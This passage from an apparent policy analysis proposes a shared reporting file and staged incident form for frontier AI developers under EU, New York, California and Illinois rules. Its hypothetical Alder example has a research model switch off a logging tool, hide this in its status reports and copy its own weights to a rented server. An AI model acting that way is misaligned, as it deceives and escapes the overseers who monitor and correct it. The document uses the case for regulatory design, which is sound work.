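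The weak point is that the developer chooses the threshold. A company that set its third tier at 95 tasks would rarely have to write a new report. The shared file would not prevent this, but officials would see the 95 in the same field where another company had entered 75.

### One incident form, completed in stages

The incident form works like FIRE, the banks' form, except that it refers to the rest of the file. The developer would complete it in three stages:

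1. The first notice goes out at the earliest deadline that applies and reaches every authority whose law covers the event. It starts with the four items New York requires: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use. It adds the EU's items, which include the harm, the chain of events, the version identifier and the developer's response. Where a fact is missing, the developer enters "not yet known", which the Code allows.
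2. While the incident remains open, an interim report every four weeks gives only what has changed.
3. The final report, due 60 days after the incident is resolved, adds the root cause, the safeguards that failed and any earlier near misses. It goes to every authority that received the first notice.

In one field, the developer names any risk claim that the event contradicts. That claim then needs a new report under the change rule, so the file cannot go on describing a model as controllable after it has escaped control. Sending the final report to the states would also correct the first accounts they received.

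Members of the public can report incidents through the same New York mechanism as developers, according to the New York State Senate's text. The first four items therefore have to make sense to someone who has never seen the company's logs.

A developer's lawyers might object to reporting to California after three days when its law allows 15, because early information is often wrong. The "not yet known" entries reduce this risk, as does the state laws' exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Waiting would also gain the developer little secrecy, since New York would already have the report and could share it.

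### Alder from May to October 2027

Suppose a large developer releases Alder-1 in the EU and all three states on Monday 3 May 2027. The developer has already registered and given the AI Office its framework.

On 17 June, day 45, the developer releases Alder-2, which has had further training and retains more of its earlier work. Its virus score is 72, so the change rule required a new report before release. The developer has added the filters it promised for the higher tier. It revises the file's list of versions, biological claim, test results and entry on filters, and leaves the developer part unchanged.

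At 09:00 on Friday 2 July, day 60, security staff find that Alder-2-R, the researchers' version, has switched off a logging tool, disguised this in its status reports and copied its own weights to a rented server. They shut the server down within an hour, and nobody is hurt. The EU counts this as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the states count it as deception of the developer's monitors that materially increases catastrophic risk.

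The earliest deadline is the 72-hour one in New York and Illinois, which falls on Monday 5 July at 09:00. The developer sends one first notice to all four authorities that morning. On 16 July it files a new claim about loss of control, because its old claim was that the monitors would catch such behaviour. It resolves the incident on 12 August.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Documents if written separately | Documents with the shared file |
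|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May, day 0 | Release | 2 (EU report, public report) | 2 (the file, a public extract) |
| 17 June, day 45 | Update | 2 | 2 (revised file, public extract) |
| 5 to 17 July, days 63 to 75 | First incident reports | 4 | 1 |
| 16 July, day 74 | New claim on loss of control, for the EU | 1 | 1 |
| 30 July, day 88 | Internal-use summaries for the states | 3 | 1 |
| 2 August, day 91 | Interim incident report | 1 | 1 |
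| 11 October, day 161 | Final incident report | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | 9 |

The drop from 14 to 9 documents overstates the saving from a shared file. Even without one, a sensible developer would write one incident statement and one internal-use summary for all three states, which brings the first total down to 10, so the file saves a single document. It would save more work within the documents. In June the developer would revise a few entries instead of rewriting two reports, and in July staff still investigating would describe the event once. The developer would save little on testing, since the Code calls for a full risk assessment whenever a model report needs an update.

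The developer would still renew its registrations separately from the shared file, and the Illinois audit would still begin in 2028. If the copied model had been about to attack a hospital, the 24-hour warning would have gone separately to whichever authority could protect the hospital, probably by telephone.

The four authorities could also reach different conclusions from the same pages. The AI Office might decide that the May claim about loss of control was never justified and restrict the model. California's Attorney General would have to decide whether the developer had broken its own framework or misled the public, and might find that it had done neither.

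### Software, expiry dates and new questions

Software should be able to read the file's identifiers, dates, scores, ranges, choices from a list, and links between claims and records. Arguments would remain ordinary prose. The software could then reject a claim with no evidence, or a test record for a version that does not exist. After an incident, it could list within seconds every claim that depended on Alder-1-R. Illinois already requires machine-readable risk summaries, and New York's legislature found "standardized" disclosures necessary, although its act specifies only the topics. These checks would catch gaps and inconsistencies, but they would not catch a poor test with every field complete.

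Each named test would have an expiry date because AI tests become outdated quickly. Six months is a reasonable default, since the Code already calls for developers to update reports on their most capable models that often. Six months can still be too long, as it was for ARC-AGI-3, so a test should also expire when any model scores 90% or when its questions appear in training data. Developers could still report results from an expired test, but not as the only evidence for a claim.

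Replacing a test would break the series of scores, much as a change of accounting standard does. The developer can reconcile the old and new tests by running both once on the same model. If Alder scores 60 on the old virus test and 22 on the new one, officials can see that a later model's 35 on the new test is a rise from 22, not a fall from 60. They could not work out from these scores how large the rise would have been on the old test.

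Regulators will also want to ask questions that nobody foresaw. The drug dossier lets each region add requirements without limit, while FIRE does not let fully aligned authorities add any. A workable compromise would let an authority add a new question to its own regional part if it cites its legal power to ask, explains why no existing field answers the question, and sets an end date two years away. If a second authority adopted the question in that time, the body that maintains the format would move it into the common parts. Otherwise, the question would lapse unless the first authority renewed it.

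After Alder's escape, for example, New York might want every developer to state how many of its internal models can switch off their own monitoring. The state's office has rulemaking authority, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and can already decide what the registration statement must contain. The AI Office could ask signatories directly, because the Code obliges developers to provide details of their safeguards on request. California's office may have less room to add the question, since the state's act prescribes what an incident report contains. It could leave the question out, or developers could answer it voluntarily, reusing their New York wording.
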